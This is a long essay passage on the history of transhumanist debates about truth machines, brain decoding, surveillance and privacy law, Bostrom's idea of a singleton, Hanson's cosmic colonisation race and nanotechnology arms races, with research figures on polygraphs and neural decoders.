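Yudkowsky (1998) found the truth machine plausible but not the happy ending. In a post of 17 December, he predicted widespread violent chaos, followed by totally new forms of government. He thought the machine would strengthen every kind of power: "Democracies could enforce honesty; dictators could enforce obedience." A dictator could, for instance, ask each general once a week whether he was planning a coup.

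Yudkowsky expected the democracies to win in the end, but only after they had stopped being democratic for a time. He did not explain why they would win. He described the United States as a set of factions that competed to please the public. If a truth machine threatened to put most politicians and officials out of work, he argued, the factions would stop competing and unite against the public to protect those jobs.

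Nine months later somebody asked whether a truth machine ought to come before nanotechnology, as a safeguard. Yudkowsky answered that it was the same category of threat as nanotechnology. He thought it would certainly increase a government's power over its citizens. In Western democracies it might "maybe" help citizens control the government, if they could interrogate politicians. But he put the chance that Congress would leave any private use legal, even voluntary use, at "virtually zero". He could think of only two ways around a ban, throwing Congress out by other means or broadcasting tested statements from abroad. If the public managed to use the machine on its rulers, he guessed that 95% of members of Congress, senior officials and company executives would have to go, and he was inclined to think those people would use the machine to set up a dictatorship first. Another subscriber, Stephen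 Adamson, expected people in power to suppress the invention, or at least to deny it federal funding.

It may seem odd that Yudkowsky expected a ban on voluntary tests, since a politician could simply decline to take one. But declining is costly once others accept. Suppose that anyone may take the test in public. The most honest candidate for an office takes it, because it costs nothing and embarrasses everyone else. Voters then assume that the candidates who declined are less honest than average. The better ones among them now have a reason to take it too, and this continues until only the worst still refuse. Dishonest officials would therefore have to ban the machine, because avoiding it would not save them. *On Lying*, a discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias, adds a related case: even if every politician refuses, a whistleblower who passes is much harder to dismiss. (*On Lying* also has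 the reply that the powerful have plenty of other ways to oppress people.)

Unfortunately, ordinary people face the same pressure. If most people agree to take a test, employers and police will wonder about those who refuse. A legal right to refuse protects people only if the law also stops others from treating refusal as a confession.

The polygraph, or lie detector, gives some evidence on how legislators behave. It records heart rate and similar signals while an examiner asks questions. According to Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002), an estimated 400,000 American workers a year suffered because they had wrongly failed a polygraph test, and Congress banned most employers from using the tests but exempted government agencies. By 2002, 62% of police departments required applicants to take one, up from 19% in 1964, and the federal government had more than 500 examiners.

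So the government had kept the polygraph for itself in 1988, eleven years before Yudkowsky predicted that it would do the same with a truth machine. But Congress was protecting workers from a machine that made mistakes, a reason that would not apply to one that made none. The agencies were also testing their own recruits and staff rather than the public. The polygraph case shows that a legislature will readily write one rule for the state and another for everybody else. That is less than Yudkowsky claimed, but it still matters for who would end up holding a better machine.

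### Sincere people who are wrong

Robin Hanson, whose opinion Bostrom had wanted in 1997, raised a different doubt on the same day as Yudkowsky's first post. Hanson (1998) agreed that brain scans would probably reveal deliberate lies, but he worried that people are conscious of very little of what goes on in their heads, and that the unconscious part is good at deceiving them to their own advantage. His examples were a suitor who sincerely believes he will love a woman forever, and politicians who sincerely believe that public schools are best for everyone but send their own children to private ones. All of them would pass a scan for deliberate lies. Hanson quoted another subscriber, John Clark, who thought that Hitler had really believed he was doing good, and that the worst monsters are sincere.

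Novelists had already found several versions of this problem. SF Encyclopedia's *Lie Detectors* lists a 1965 story in which a machine acquits a deluded man who believes he is innocent, a 1957 story whose hero avoids detection by making statements that are literally true but misleading, and a 1949 story in which hypnosis erases the guilty memory.

Self-deception does more to protect rulers from a truth machine than it does to protect plotters. Somebody building a weapon in a basement knows he is doing it, so he would have to lie if asked. The public most wants to know whether a ruler will govern well and give up power when the time comes, but the ruler may not know, and most people think well of themselves. Citizens could still catch a great deal of ordinary corruption by asking factual questions, such as whether a minister has taken bribes or ordered somebody's arrest. Those questions would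 not catch a sincere fanatic, who might do better in politics once his cynical rivals had gone. Yudkowsky imagined something like this, a Congress in which fanatics, rationalisers and idiots replaced the lawyers.

Hanson also predicted that when people can't fake a belief, they benefit from holding the convenient one sincerely, and so from avoiding anyone who might talk them out of it. He feared "a strong and perhaps bloody" suppression of critics, like the treatment of people who doubt a war while it is being fought. He seems to have become less worried later. His Overcoming Bias post *The Future Of Lies* responds to an article in *The Economist* that predicted disaster from lie detectors, and calls that fear exaggerated.

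Yudkowsky was delighted by the point about self-deception. If evolution had selected so strongly for it, he argued, particular parts of the brain must produce it, and a scanner could find them. An "unrationalization" device would then tell people when they were fooling themselves. He compared the effect of a truth machine to an ice age and that of this device to an asteroid strike, and thought it would be good to introduce the device first. It would address Hanson's problem of sincere politicians, but only if they agreed to use it.

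Sandberg (1998) disputed the argument about brain regions. He said that if evolution had favoured a system for lying, it was probably spread widely across the brain rather than gathered in one module, since neuroscientists were giving up the idea of neat centres. That would make a lie much harder to detect than Yudkowsky supposed. Michael Lorrey (1998) thought that a perfect truth machine only needed enough sensors, because nobody could fool all of them at once. His example was the direction people look when they invent a story, though he admitted that a liar could beat this test by memorising the story beforehand.

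### Watching in both directions

The physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin, in *The Transparent Society* (1998), offered the main alternative to a truth machine that only governments hold. He assumed that cameras and databases would spread, and thought the danger was that too few people would use them. He recommended "reciprocal transparency", in which citizens can watch officials as closely as officials watch them.

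In *Omniveillance and Ubiquitous Law Enforcement* (2015), Brin extended the idea to lie detectors. He borrowed the phrase "ubiquitous law enforcement" from the novelist Vernor Vinge to describe a world in which surveillance and lie detectors that work catch nearly everyone who breaks the law. He did not think such a world had to be a tyranny. Laws against snooping would not prevent one, because a law that forbids the powerful to snoop works only if they already obey the law, and they obey it only if others can see what they do.

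He explains how this protects privacy with the example of a restaurant, where diners could easily eavesdrop on one another but mostly don't, because the others would notice. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, the room would feel more private, but people could press an ear to the screen without being seen.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2008), in *Privacy and Power*, objected that watching officials fosters liberty while watching everybody fosters control. He suggested treating a person's existing power as an exponent that determines what information is worth to them. If a citizen has an exponent of 1 and a government has an exponent of 3, doubling what both know doubles the value for the citizen and multiplies it by eight for the government, so equal access would leave the citizen further behind.

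Brin answered, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, that free societies had already found ways to deal with unequal power. They set elites against one another, such as unions against management and regulators against tycoons, and citizens combine what little power they each have by joining campaigning organisations. His best example was police officers arresting people for filming them. He wrote that judges threw out those arrests every time. He also asked who, if not the powerful, would decide which people were powerful enough to deserve watching.

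Brin's example depends on the judge as well as the camera, because the film reached someone who was independent of the police and could overrule them. His method therefore seems to need several centres of power, each able to act on what it sees. That is easiest to imagine in a country with courts, a free press and elections, or in a world with many such countries. A world government could have all of these internally. But if it captured its own courts, no outside state could shelter the person with the film, and even a perfectly informed public that knew its rulers were liars would still have to remove them. Brin acknowledges this possibility in a section of his book on conditions under which transparency fails to make anyone accountable and secrecy may be the only hope for the "little guy".

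### A thousand innocents for each plotter

A real device makes mistakes, and in a search for very rare people the mistakes soon outnumber the successes. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003) gives the standard example. It assumes 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph test more accurate than the research supported. If examiners set the test to catch most of the spies, 8 spies and 1,598 loyal employees would fail. If they set it to avoid failing loyal employees, only 41 people would fail, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass.

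The committee had reviewed 57 studies, nearly all about specific incidents such as a mock theft. In these cases the polygraph did well above chance but well below perfection, at least with people not trained to beat it. The committee thought screening would be less accurate, because "Did you ever reveal classified information?" is a vaguer question than "Did you take the file home yesterday?" It concluded that the test was not good enough to screen staff at the Energy Department's laboratories. The department later cut its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

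A world government that wanted to find people with forbidden weapons would have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose it screens 8 billion people, 8,000 of them plotters, with a test that is right 99.9% of the time for guilty and innocent alike. The test catches 7,992 plotters and misses 8. It also flags 0.1% of the nearly 8 billion innocent people, which is about 8 million, or roughly a thousand for each plotter caught.

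How bad this is depends on what happens to the people the test flags. If an investigation takes one officer two weeks, investigating all 8 million would occupy about 320,000 officers for a year, and a world government could employ that many. If the government instead imprisons everyone who fails, it locks up 8 million people, the population of a large city, to catch a few thousand. The test would also have to be repeated, since someone innocent in January may be plotting by June. If a bracelet like the one imagined earlier tested its wearer every day with this accuracy, it would flag the average innocent person about once every three years.

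A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Another round at 99.9% would reduce the 8 million innocents to about 8,000, and a third would leave 8, while the number of missed plotters would rise only from 8 to 24. But repeated tests tend to repeat their mistakes, because a person who failed when questioning made her anxious will be anxious the next time too. The National Research Council noted that doctors can screen for rare diseases because they usually have a more accurate test for patients who test positive on the first, and that the polygraph had no such follow-up test.

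The 24 also matter because, as Sandberg argued in 1997, one group that gets through may be enough. But a plotter who expects to be caught may never start. The National Research Council thought that polygraphs probably deter people, and that this depends on how accurate people believe they are, whether or not that belief is correct. That would give a world government a reason to exaggerate its machine's accuracy and to discourage anyone from checking it.

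An imperfect machine would work much better for Brin's purpose, testing rulers, than for testing the whole population. Suppose citizens test 1,000 senior officials, of whom 100 take bribes. The same 99.9% test would find all or nearly all of the 100 and wrongly accuse about one honest official. It would work better because bribe-taking officials are common compared with people building doomsday weapons, and there are few officials to test. However, rulers have more say than the population over who gets tested.

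### Lies in the scanner

Yudkowsky thought it "might be very easy" to detect lying with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain to infer which parts are active. Nearly 28 years later, nobody has a machine that reliably detects lies outside the laboratory.

*Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* describes two approaches that researchers have tried. An investigator can show a suspect a picture of the crime scene and look for signs that the brain recognises it. Or the investigator can look for signs of conflict, on the theory that the truth comes naturally and a liar has to hold it back. The first approach is more modest, since recognition shows only that a person has seen something before, and an innocent witness may have seen it too.

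These experiments often involve very few people. *Neurophysiological Approaches to Lie Detection*, a review from 2025, reports a recognition test that used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers showed ten people faces and judged whether they recognised each one, with a median accuracy of 81.9%. If that figure held for guilty and innocent people alike, the test would catch 8 of the 10 spies in the polygraph example and accuse about 1,800 loyal employees, which is slightly worse than the National Research Council's imagined polygraph. Artificial intelligence has not solved the problem either. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* criticises a system that looked for lies in people's faces, pulse and eye movements during video calls. Its makers reported high accuracy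 on four participants, whom they had told to describe pictures falsely.

A person told to lie has nothing to lose and may not really be deceiving anyone, whereas a suspect has every reason to spoil the test. In one scanner experiment, people who wiggled a finger or toe cut the accuracy of lie detection from nearly perfect to about a third. Yudkowsky had foreseen such resistance and argued that the machine would report it. That may be right for someone who hums or shakes his head. If so, such tricks protect people only where refusal is allowed, because a government that punishes refusal can also punish wiggling. Tricks that an examiner can't see are more useful, and the National Research Council said in 2003 that nobody knew whether a liar could imitate an honest person well enough to fool an examiner trained to spot such tricks.

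### Words, images and inner speech

A contributor to Edge, a website that asks scientists and writers a question each year, once predicted that reliable lie detection would be much easier to achieve than accurate mind-reading. But so far, machines that turn brain activity into words and pictures have improved quickly, while lie detectors have not. This is probably partly because of the training data. A researcher who wants to decode words knows which sentence the volunteer heard or typed, and can collect thousands of examples. Nobody has thousands of reliably labelled recordings of frightened people telling real lies.

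The best recent result without surgery comes from Meta. Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, recorded the brain activity of 35 healthy volunteers while they typed sentences they had just memorised. Their system, Brain2Qwerty, reconstructed the sentences from the recordings. With magnetoencephalography (MEG), in which a helmet-like scanner detects the magnetic fields of active brain cells, it got 29% of characters wrong on average, with 18% for the best participant and 47% for the worst. With EEG, which is far cheaper and more portable, the error rate was 65%.

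The science journalist Eric Dolan reports in *Scientists decode typed sentences from brain activity without surgery* that all the volunteers were skilled touch typists. The system relies heavily on the brain's commands to the fingers, so it reads what a person has decided to do, and a prisoner could defeat it by not typing.

Decoding heard speech is harder. *Technical Report MEG2text* (2026) tries to improve on a benchmark with more than 100 hours of MEG recordings of people listening to speech. The computer is given the moment each word began and has to rank fifty candidates for the word. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), which describes a contest on the same data, notes that decoders with no fixed list of words have only recently done better than chance on recordings from outside the skull.

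The amount of training matters a great deal for anyone who wants to read unwilling minds. Brains differ, so a decoder that works on one person usually works badly on another, and *Cross-Subject Generalization in Decoding Perceived Speech from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026) still adjusts its system with recordings from each new person. As long as this takes many hours in a scanner, a subject can defeat the machine by refusing to help train it. That protection is getting weaker:

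- A decoder that extracts the gist of language from fMRI once needed most of a day with each person and now needs about an hour, according to the Ukrainian outlet 2plus2's *Слова без голосу* (2026).
- Brain-IT, an Israeli system that reconstructs the pictures people are looking at, gets from one hour of a new person's scans what earlier methods got from about 40, as Business Today's *This AI system can turn brain activity into images* reports.
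- *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) presents a decoder for viewed images that works on new people and new scanners without any retraining.
- The competition's organisers have included eight people for whom contestants get no training recordings at all.

Even so, these systems mostly decode what a person sees and hears, and he can shut his eyes or think about something else. Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin, who built the original fMRI language decoder, reported in 2023 that volunteers could block it by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story.

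Inner speech, the voice in which many people talk to themselves, is closer to what a truth machine or a secret policeman would need to read. The strongest results in decoding it require brain surgery. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports on four people who had lost clear speech through motor neurone disease or a stroke and had electrodes implanted in the part of the brain that controls movement. Three of them silently spoke sentences on cue. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoders got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong. With 125,000 words, tested on two of the participants, the error rate ranged from 26% to 54%. The researchers had trained the decoders on up to an hour of cued inner speech, as well as earlier recordings of the participants trying to talk aloud.

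The researchers then checked whether the implants picked up thoughts that nobody had asked for. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, with no instruction to use words, and the decoder produced numbers that tended to rise as they counted. A participant who was memorising a row of arrows seems to have rehearsed them in words, and the researchers could tell the directions apart. But when people thought about a question, such as their favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. So the implants reveal some of what people think unprompted, but far less than a transcript would. Decoding may also not improve indefinitely, since some people do much of their thinking without words.

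Machines can decode very little inner speech without surgery. *The current status of foundation models in decoding inner speech* (Sümer-Arpak, Saini and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and reports weak results. One EEG system had to identify which of six words a person was silently saying and was right 16.5% of the time, about the same as guessing (16.7%). Another system, which measures blood flow by shining infrared light through the skull, attempted to decode free sentences from four people and got 84% of the words wrong. A government in 2026 could not read a population's thoughts with systems like these, and it could not put electrodes in 8 billion heads to get better results.

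### The lock and the law

Kunz and colleagues also built protections for their patients. They trained one decoder to treat inner speech as silence and respond only when the person tried to talk. They added a password to a decoder of inner speech, so that it stays off until the user thinks of a particular phrase. In tests with one participant, the system correctly recognized whether the user had thought of the phrase 98.75% of the time. This works well for a patient whose doctors act in her interest, but whoever controls the software can remove the password. The patient's privacy therefore depends on the people who run the device and on the laws that bind them.

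Few laws deal with brain data specifically. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells EEG headsets, to delete a former senator's brain recordings, made with a headset he had bought. In 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws. The closest thing to a worldwide rule is a recommendation on neurotechnology that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2025, which is not legally binding.

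The two American laws are aimed at businesses, and California's, like the polygraph ban, does not cover government agencies. This makes little practical difference today because no agency has a machine that can read private thoughts. If somebody builds one, a law written for headset companies will not settle who may test a politician or whether the police may test everybody else, questions the Extropians raised in 1998. National laws can at least differ on this, and a person who objects to one country's rules may be able to move to another, whereas a world government would set the same rules for everybody.

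## 1998 to 2006: the idea of a singleton

In 1997 Bostrom asked whether a world government could keep nanotechnology out of the wrong hands. A year later he wrote about a broader idea, the singleton, named after the term in set theory for a set with only one member. In a post of 8 September 1998, he defined it as a power that faces no external competition, so that only physics and its own standards constrain it. His "singleton thesis" was that a permanent singleton would form "in the non-distant future".

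Bostrom was replying to Yudkowsky, who had taken a singleton to mean a world without competition. He said this could be misleading, because a singleton would have no outside rivals but might allow competition among its own inhabitants as fierce as any in nature.

On 22 November, Bostrom (1998) admitted that he was still looking for a really good definition of a singleton. He explained that it could contain many independent minds, including human ones, and that the idea had more to do with "global efficiency" than with having a single mind. His example of inefficiency was a race to colonise space, which Hanson had modelled that year. He left open what the efficiency was for, but one possible goal was to let humans and their successors pursue their own goals without coercion.

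Peter McCluskey, another subscriber, suggested calling this a "noncoercive world government" (McCluskey 1998). He added that the phrase probably sounded odd because it was difficult to satisfy all of Bostrom's desires together. Bostrom replied the same day that people can be free from coercion without getting everything they want. His example was a society of uploads much like his "Safe Libertarian Future" of 1997, except that theft was now impossible as well as violence.

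This deals with theft and assault, but not with Bostrom's own example. Suppose some uploads want to leave and claim the nearest stars before anyone else does. They are not attacking anybody, but a singleton that wants to prevent a wasteful race has to stop them, and they will call that coercion. So McCluskey had a point, at least where people want things that nobody owns yet.

Hanson thought Bostrom was describing what economists call Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. One could then describe the whole system as optimising something, instead of as a set of agents in conflict. Taken literally, this definition does not require a government, because independent countries that made every worthwhile bargain would also count as a singleton. A world in which one person owned everything and refused to give any of it up would count too.

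### Is the idea too broad to be useful?

By the time Bostrom published *What is a Singleton?*, he had gone back to requiring a single agency at the top, secure against every threat to its supremacy. He noted that even a government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach.

Many things could count as a singleton, including a world democracy, a world dictatorship, or an uploaded mind enhanced enough to take over the world. A superintelligent machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, so unobtrusively that people hardly noticed it in daily life. Bostrom warned against assuming that a singleton would be rigid, unimaginative and prone to micromanagement just because large human bureaucracies are.

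Two of Bostrom's forms of singleton have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced cultures come to hold fundamentally the same values. The other is a moral code whose followers favour one another.

Suppose, for example, that a country loses 10 units a year by following such a code, and would gain 40 if the whole world treated it favourably. If followers can always recognise one another, a country gains by joining once more than a quarter of the world has joined. But a country could also pretend to follow the code. If members catch only half of the pretenders, honest membership is better than pretending only once more than half the world has joined. If they catch only a fifth, pretending is always better, even when every other country is a member. A code like this therefore depends on inexpensive, reliable checking, and something other than self-interest has to bring in enough members to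 pass the threshold.

The same technology that would help a dictator find dissidents could thus help a singleton with no dictator. Bostrom also required the code to be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, which rules out ordinary diplomatic manners. The mechanism does not favour good codes over bad ones, so one that required its followers to persecute a minority could spread in the same way.

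Bostrom wrote that all singletons share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems. By definition, then, a singleton could stop an arms race, but the definition doesn't establish whether any particular kind could form or what it would cost to run. Bostrom was more cautious here than in 1997, when he wrote "but so what?" He conceded that some kinds would add expensive layers of bureaucracy, and that the cost might or might not exceed the gains from coordination.

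The concept is still useful because it exposes a gap in the argument he had made on the mailing list. Dangerous technology may require the world to coordinate, but a government is only one way to do that. Later writers have broadened the idea. Pablo and MichaelA (2021), in a wiki entry for the Effective Altruism Forum, count humanity as a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent. Under that definition, the word describes an outcome but doesn't explain what would produce it.

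### The race to the stars

Bostrom's note lists four problems that a singleton might solve. Two of them, arms races and one group's seizure of a decisive technological advantage, were familiar from 1997. The other two were newer, and both involve selection. If enough independent agents compete for long enough, the winners' habits become dominant, whether or not anyone likes the result.

The first comes from Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Carl Feynman, who had argued with Bostrom about assemblers, inspired the paper with a comment that selection might determine how colonists on a frontier behave. The model works as follows:

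1. Colonists settle at a star, build up resources there, and then launch "seeds" towards further stars. Whoever lands first at a star keeps it, because it is hard to enforce a claim to a place that nobody has reached.
2. The colonists have different values, or values that change over the generations, and each colony does as it likes. Some colonists would rather stay and build a civilisation. Others want to keep moving.
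3. After long enough, the only colonists left at the frontier are those who moved at the highest average speed they could sustain. The rest have fallen behind.
4. At that speed, each colony has on average exactly one successful offspring. If it had two, some of its descendants could give up a little growth, leave a little sooner and pull ahead of everyone else, so the old frontier would no longer be the frontier.

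A colony with resources *R* can launch *R*/*C* seeds if each requires *C* resources. If it must launch *A* seeds for one to survive the trip, then *R*/(*CA*) arrive. The frontier moves at the highest speed for which this number is at least one.

A colony might therefore launch a trillion seeds and lose all but one to dust and cosmic rays. If the risk is the same for every kilometre, making seeds tough enough to halve it reduces the number needed to its square root, so a million of these tougher seeds could do as well. Colonists would therefore be willing to use up to a million times as many resources on each one. Either way, they use nearly everything they gather to reach the next star. Colonists who fall behind still have the same preferences as those at the frontier, so they hurry to catch up instead of settling down.

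In the model, the race continues even if no colonist is greedy or stupid. A colony that thinks the race is a tragedy can drop out, but the colonies that keep racing then take over the frontier.

The colonists in Hanson's model leave a lot behind, despite what his title suggests. He compared the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry have no use for resources that take a long time to exploit, such as most of a star's mass. Hanson offered the model partly to explain how a wave of colonists could have passed through our part of the galaxy and left so much unused. A slower second wave might settle what the first one ignored. Hanson said he had not considered this possibility much, and thought this was perhaps the most serious omission in his analysis. If a second wave is likely, the race wastes much less than Bostrom's phrase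 "burn up our cosmic commons" implies.

The model also implies a deadline for any authority that wants to prevent the race. On the mailing list in March 1998, Hanson pointed out that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead of the wave grow roughly exponentially with their lead. A government with perfect surveillance could see them leave and still be unable to stop them. It would have to control launches before the first successful one, while everybody still lived around one star.

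Wei Dai, another subscriber, looked for a solution without a single authority, in which colonists in the same area would enforce property rights against one another. Hanson replied that the colonists in each region would still fear falling behind neighbouring regions. Wei Dai wondered whether the pressure to keep up would apply only at the borders and leave the interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said somebody would have to work out a model to see.

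*Space races*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raises a different objection, about how far each seed travels. It notes that Hanson's colonists move in short hops, so selection has many generations to work on. If colonists can launch probes straight to very distant places, there are only a few generations, and the launches need not use much of the available resources. The first senders' values are then more likely to survive the journey, although competition among the senders might still push them to use more resources to travel faster.

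Ten years after his model, Hanson wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that the colonists' character would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Living things have so far coordinated only locally, within a body or a tribe. The colonisation race is therefore a good reason to want a singleton if the assumptions hold, but it doesn't make one more likely.

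### Minds that never rest

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom applied similar reasoning to society as a whole. He argued that evolution might eliminate everything we care about while continuing to produce intelligence and complexity, even though people tend to assume that it leads to richer and more worthwhile forms of life.

He described two ways this could happen among uploads, who could copy and redesign themselves. In the first, they gradually hand over their mental functions to specialised programs that perform them better. The resulting systems are extremely productive, but perhaps nobody in them is conscious. In the second, minds remain conscious but have no time for friendship, art, games or humour, because those who spend all their time on repetitive work earn more and make more copies of themselves.

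A small difference in growth rates is enough for one group to vastly outnumber another. Suppose half the world's minds work constantly and increase by 2% a year, while the other half see their friends in the evenings and increase by 1%. After 500 years, the workers outnumber the others by about 138 to 1, even though nobody has attacked anybody and every individual may have been free to choose.

Bostrom thought a singleton could prevent this by "deliberately reshaping the fitness function", which means changing what helps a mind to multiply. For example, it could tax the constant workers and subsidise the others until both groups grew at the same rate. One country could do the same within its borders, but its economy would then grow more slowly than its neighbours', and the countries without the tax would come to dominate. He therefore thought the problem might need a worldwide solution.

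The argument is valid, but it assumes that people who value friendship insist on having it now. A patient mind could work constantly for 500 years, keep its share of the population, and enjoy itself afterwards, provided it still wanted friends and the competition had ended. It is also unclear how soon the problem would arise. Human generations are long and people change their customs much faster than their genes, so a world without uploads probably has a long time to think about it. A singleton would also have to know which traits deserve protection. If it guessed wrong, it could eliminate the things people value more thoroughly than competition would, because they would have nowhere else to survive.

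### Tracks into the future

Competition selects the values of Hanson's colonists and Bostrom's uploads. Bostrom had also considered the opposite possibility, in which people gain so much control over the world and themselves that their deepest wishes determine what happens. He called the resulting claim the "track hypothesis" in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, an essay he wrote in 1997 and revised until September 1998.

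A track is a course of development that a civilisation, once on it, is unlikely to leave without outside intervention. The hypothesis is that civilisations like ours have only one possible track, or a small number. Bostrom illustrated it with a story he admitted was somewhat ludicrous. In every civilisation like ours, one of two religions emerges, with roughly equal probability. Its followers are so zealous and well organised that they come to dominate their culture. They then use drugs and implanted electrodes to keep members and win converts. Each success makes the next one easier, until the religion controls the Earth and starts to rebuild the cosmos according to its values, perhaps as giant centrifuges that spin trillions of copies of a prayer. Once one of the religions has emerged, very little can change the outcome.

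In the general argument, technology makes people better at getting what they want, and the right drugs or implants also let them change what they want. A smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes has what philosophers call a second-order desire, a desire about his desires, and such a technology would let him satisfy it. Higher-order desires would therefore determine ordinary ones, and ordinary ones would determine more and more of the physical world. If influential people sincerely hold only a few desires at the highest level, the world can end up in only a few states. Bostrom's candidates included maximum pleasure, maximum consciousness, maximum reproduction, and the average of what people today wish they wanted. He added extinction as another possible track, though hardly anyone wants it.

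This adds to the idea of a singleton by explaining how the world could come to act as one without a conquest or a treaty, because people who all want the same thing have little to fight about. This view also moves the decisive moment to the arrival of technology for choosing desires, when the distant future would depend on what the most powerful people want. A government in power at that time could make its subjects want to obey, and would then need almost no enforcement.

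The argument's weak point is its condition that there are only a few desires at the highest level. If each person could edit only himself, the technology might well have the opposite effect. A monk could make himself more devout and a gambler could remove his fear of losing, leaving them with less in common. The range of possible futures would narrow if one group edited everybody else, or if competition favoured some values over others, but either claim would need a separate argument. In the story of the two religions, the followers have local power before they use the electrodes. Bostrom was illustrating how one might theorise about such things, and said he did not subscribe to any of the particular claims.

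### From bands to states

In the 2005 note, Bostrom replaced the singleton thesis with a weaker "singleton hypothesis", that life originating on Earth will *eventually* form a singleton. He no longer claimed that this would happen in the "non-distant future" or that the singleton would be permanent, although he thought it might be. He considered the question open, but thought the hypothesis "more likely true than not".

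Some of Bostrom's reasons were technological. He expected surveillance, mind control, communication technologies and artificial intelligence to help a singleton form, and the only obstacle he named was cryptography. But most of the helpful technologies would make a singleton easier to run, not necessarily easier to form. A country that can read its own citizens' minds doesn't gain control of its neighbours by doing so. If the neighbours have the same machines, they can use them to find foreign agents and hold themselves together. Artificial intelligence could help a singleton form if it gave one country a lead too large for the others to resist, and Bostrom thought a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might do this.

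He also thought support for a singleton could grow gradually as coordination problems became more obvious, or suddenly after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, which is evidence that disasters lead countries to build international institutions, although both were too weak to overrule a great power.

His other reason was the historical trend towards larger-scale organisation. People once lived in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they now also have multinational organisations and regional alliances. If the trend continues, it ends with a single organisation at the top.

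There is good evidence for the early part of this trend. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) report in *More People, Fewer States* that the number of separate tribes and states has fallen from tens of thousands to a few hundred. They measured the sizes of states over 5,000 years and calculated an "effective number" of states, which gives large states more weight than small ones. If that number keeps falling at the same rate, it will reach one around the year 3700 when states are measured by area, around 5000 when they are measured by population, and about 4600 on a combined estimate. Taagepera and Nemčok stress that "projections are not predictions". According to PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, they compare the projections to a rabbit's life expectancy, which is not much use once the rabbit meets a fox. They think a single world state is highly unlikely much before 3000.

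The recent trend has been in the opposite direction, toward more states. The United Nations' *UN Member States on the Record* lists 51 founding members in 1945 and 193 members now. Two of the founders, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia, have since broken up. Membership is an imperfect count of states. Sweden, Afghanistan and Siam joined later although they already existed in 1945, while Ukraine and Byelorussia were founding members despite belonging to the Soviet Union. But most of the increase is real, because the European empires broke up into dozens of independent countries.

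Eighty years is a short part of a 5,000-year record, and there have been reversals before. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* describes how states grow and shrink below a rough ceiling until, occasionally, one becomes much larger than any before it. Cities follow a similar pattern, and their ceiling seems to hold until new conditions allow a city to outgrow it. If that is right, extrapolating from the past is a poor way to predict when the next jump will come, or whether there will be one. It would depend on whether some new technology removes whatever is holding states at their present size.

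The last entries in Bostrom's sequence are also a different kind of body from the earlier ones. A king could tax a village and redraw its boundaries, but the United Nations and most of the other international bodies at the top of the series cannot do that to France. Although these bodies have multiplied, Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires control over taxation and territory, and by that measure the largest units today are still states. The historical trend may support the view that a singleton will emerge eventually, if that allows for another 2,500 years. A singleton in this century would have to come from something outside that trend, such as a sudden technological lead or an agreement among existing powers.

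## 1997 to 2008: plans for governing nanotechnology, and where the technology stands now

Two months after the mailing-list dispute ended, Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland made a different case for global control at a conference of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded. Bostrom expected one nanotechnology power to get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) called so large a lead unlikely. He thought several industrial countries would probably reach the technology at about the same time and nuclear weapons would protect them for a while, but he feared what would happen between countries so evenly matched.

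He had little interest in exotic weapons, such as a germ that kills people with certain genes. He wrote that killing is easy, but that doing it with impunity is hard when the enemy is numerous and well armed.

### Why equals might not stay at peace

Gubrud's first reason was the speed of rearmament. If self-copying machines double in number every fifteen minutes, a country could turn all the material and energy it can get into weapons in as little as a day. A rival that started an hour late would be four doublings behind and outnumbered sixteen to one. It could catch up once both sides ran out of material, but the side that was ahead might attack before then.

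Striking first would also give an advantage. In the Cold War, missile submarines helped keep the nuclear balance stable because nobody could find them. Gubrud expected tiny sensors to make it impossible to hide anything that large. Both sides' small machines would fill the same oceans and orbits, and as their numbers grew, each machine would be closer to an enemy. Warnings cannot travel faster than light, so an attacker who struck everywhere at once could do great damage before the other side's machines responded.

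The victim might then be unable to retaliate. Insect-sized devices could slip into a country in peacetime and disable its missiles. The attacker's deep shelters and cheap interceptors would reduce the damage from any missiles the victim still launched. Gubrud admitted that a threatened country could respond by using the new machines to build more bombs, perhaps millions. He thought the resulting balance of terror would be far worse than the old one and might still be unstable.

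The argument about rearmament depends on how fast the machines copy themselves compared with how fast a rival notices. Gubrud acknowledged that early systems would be slower and might work only in vats. If doubling takes a week, a rival that responds within a day is only about 10% behind. The argument about striking first depends only on large numbers of hostile machines being close together, so countries could reduce that danger by agreeing to keep their forces apart.

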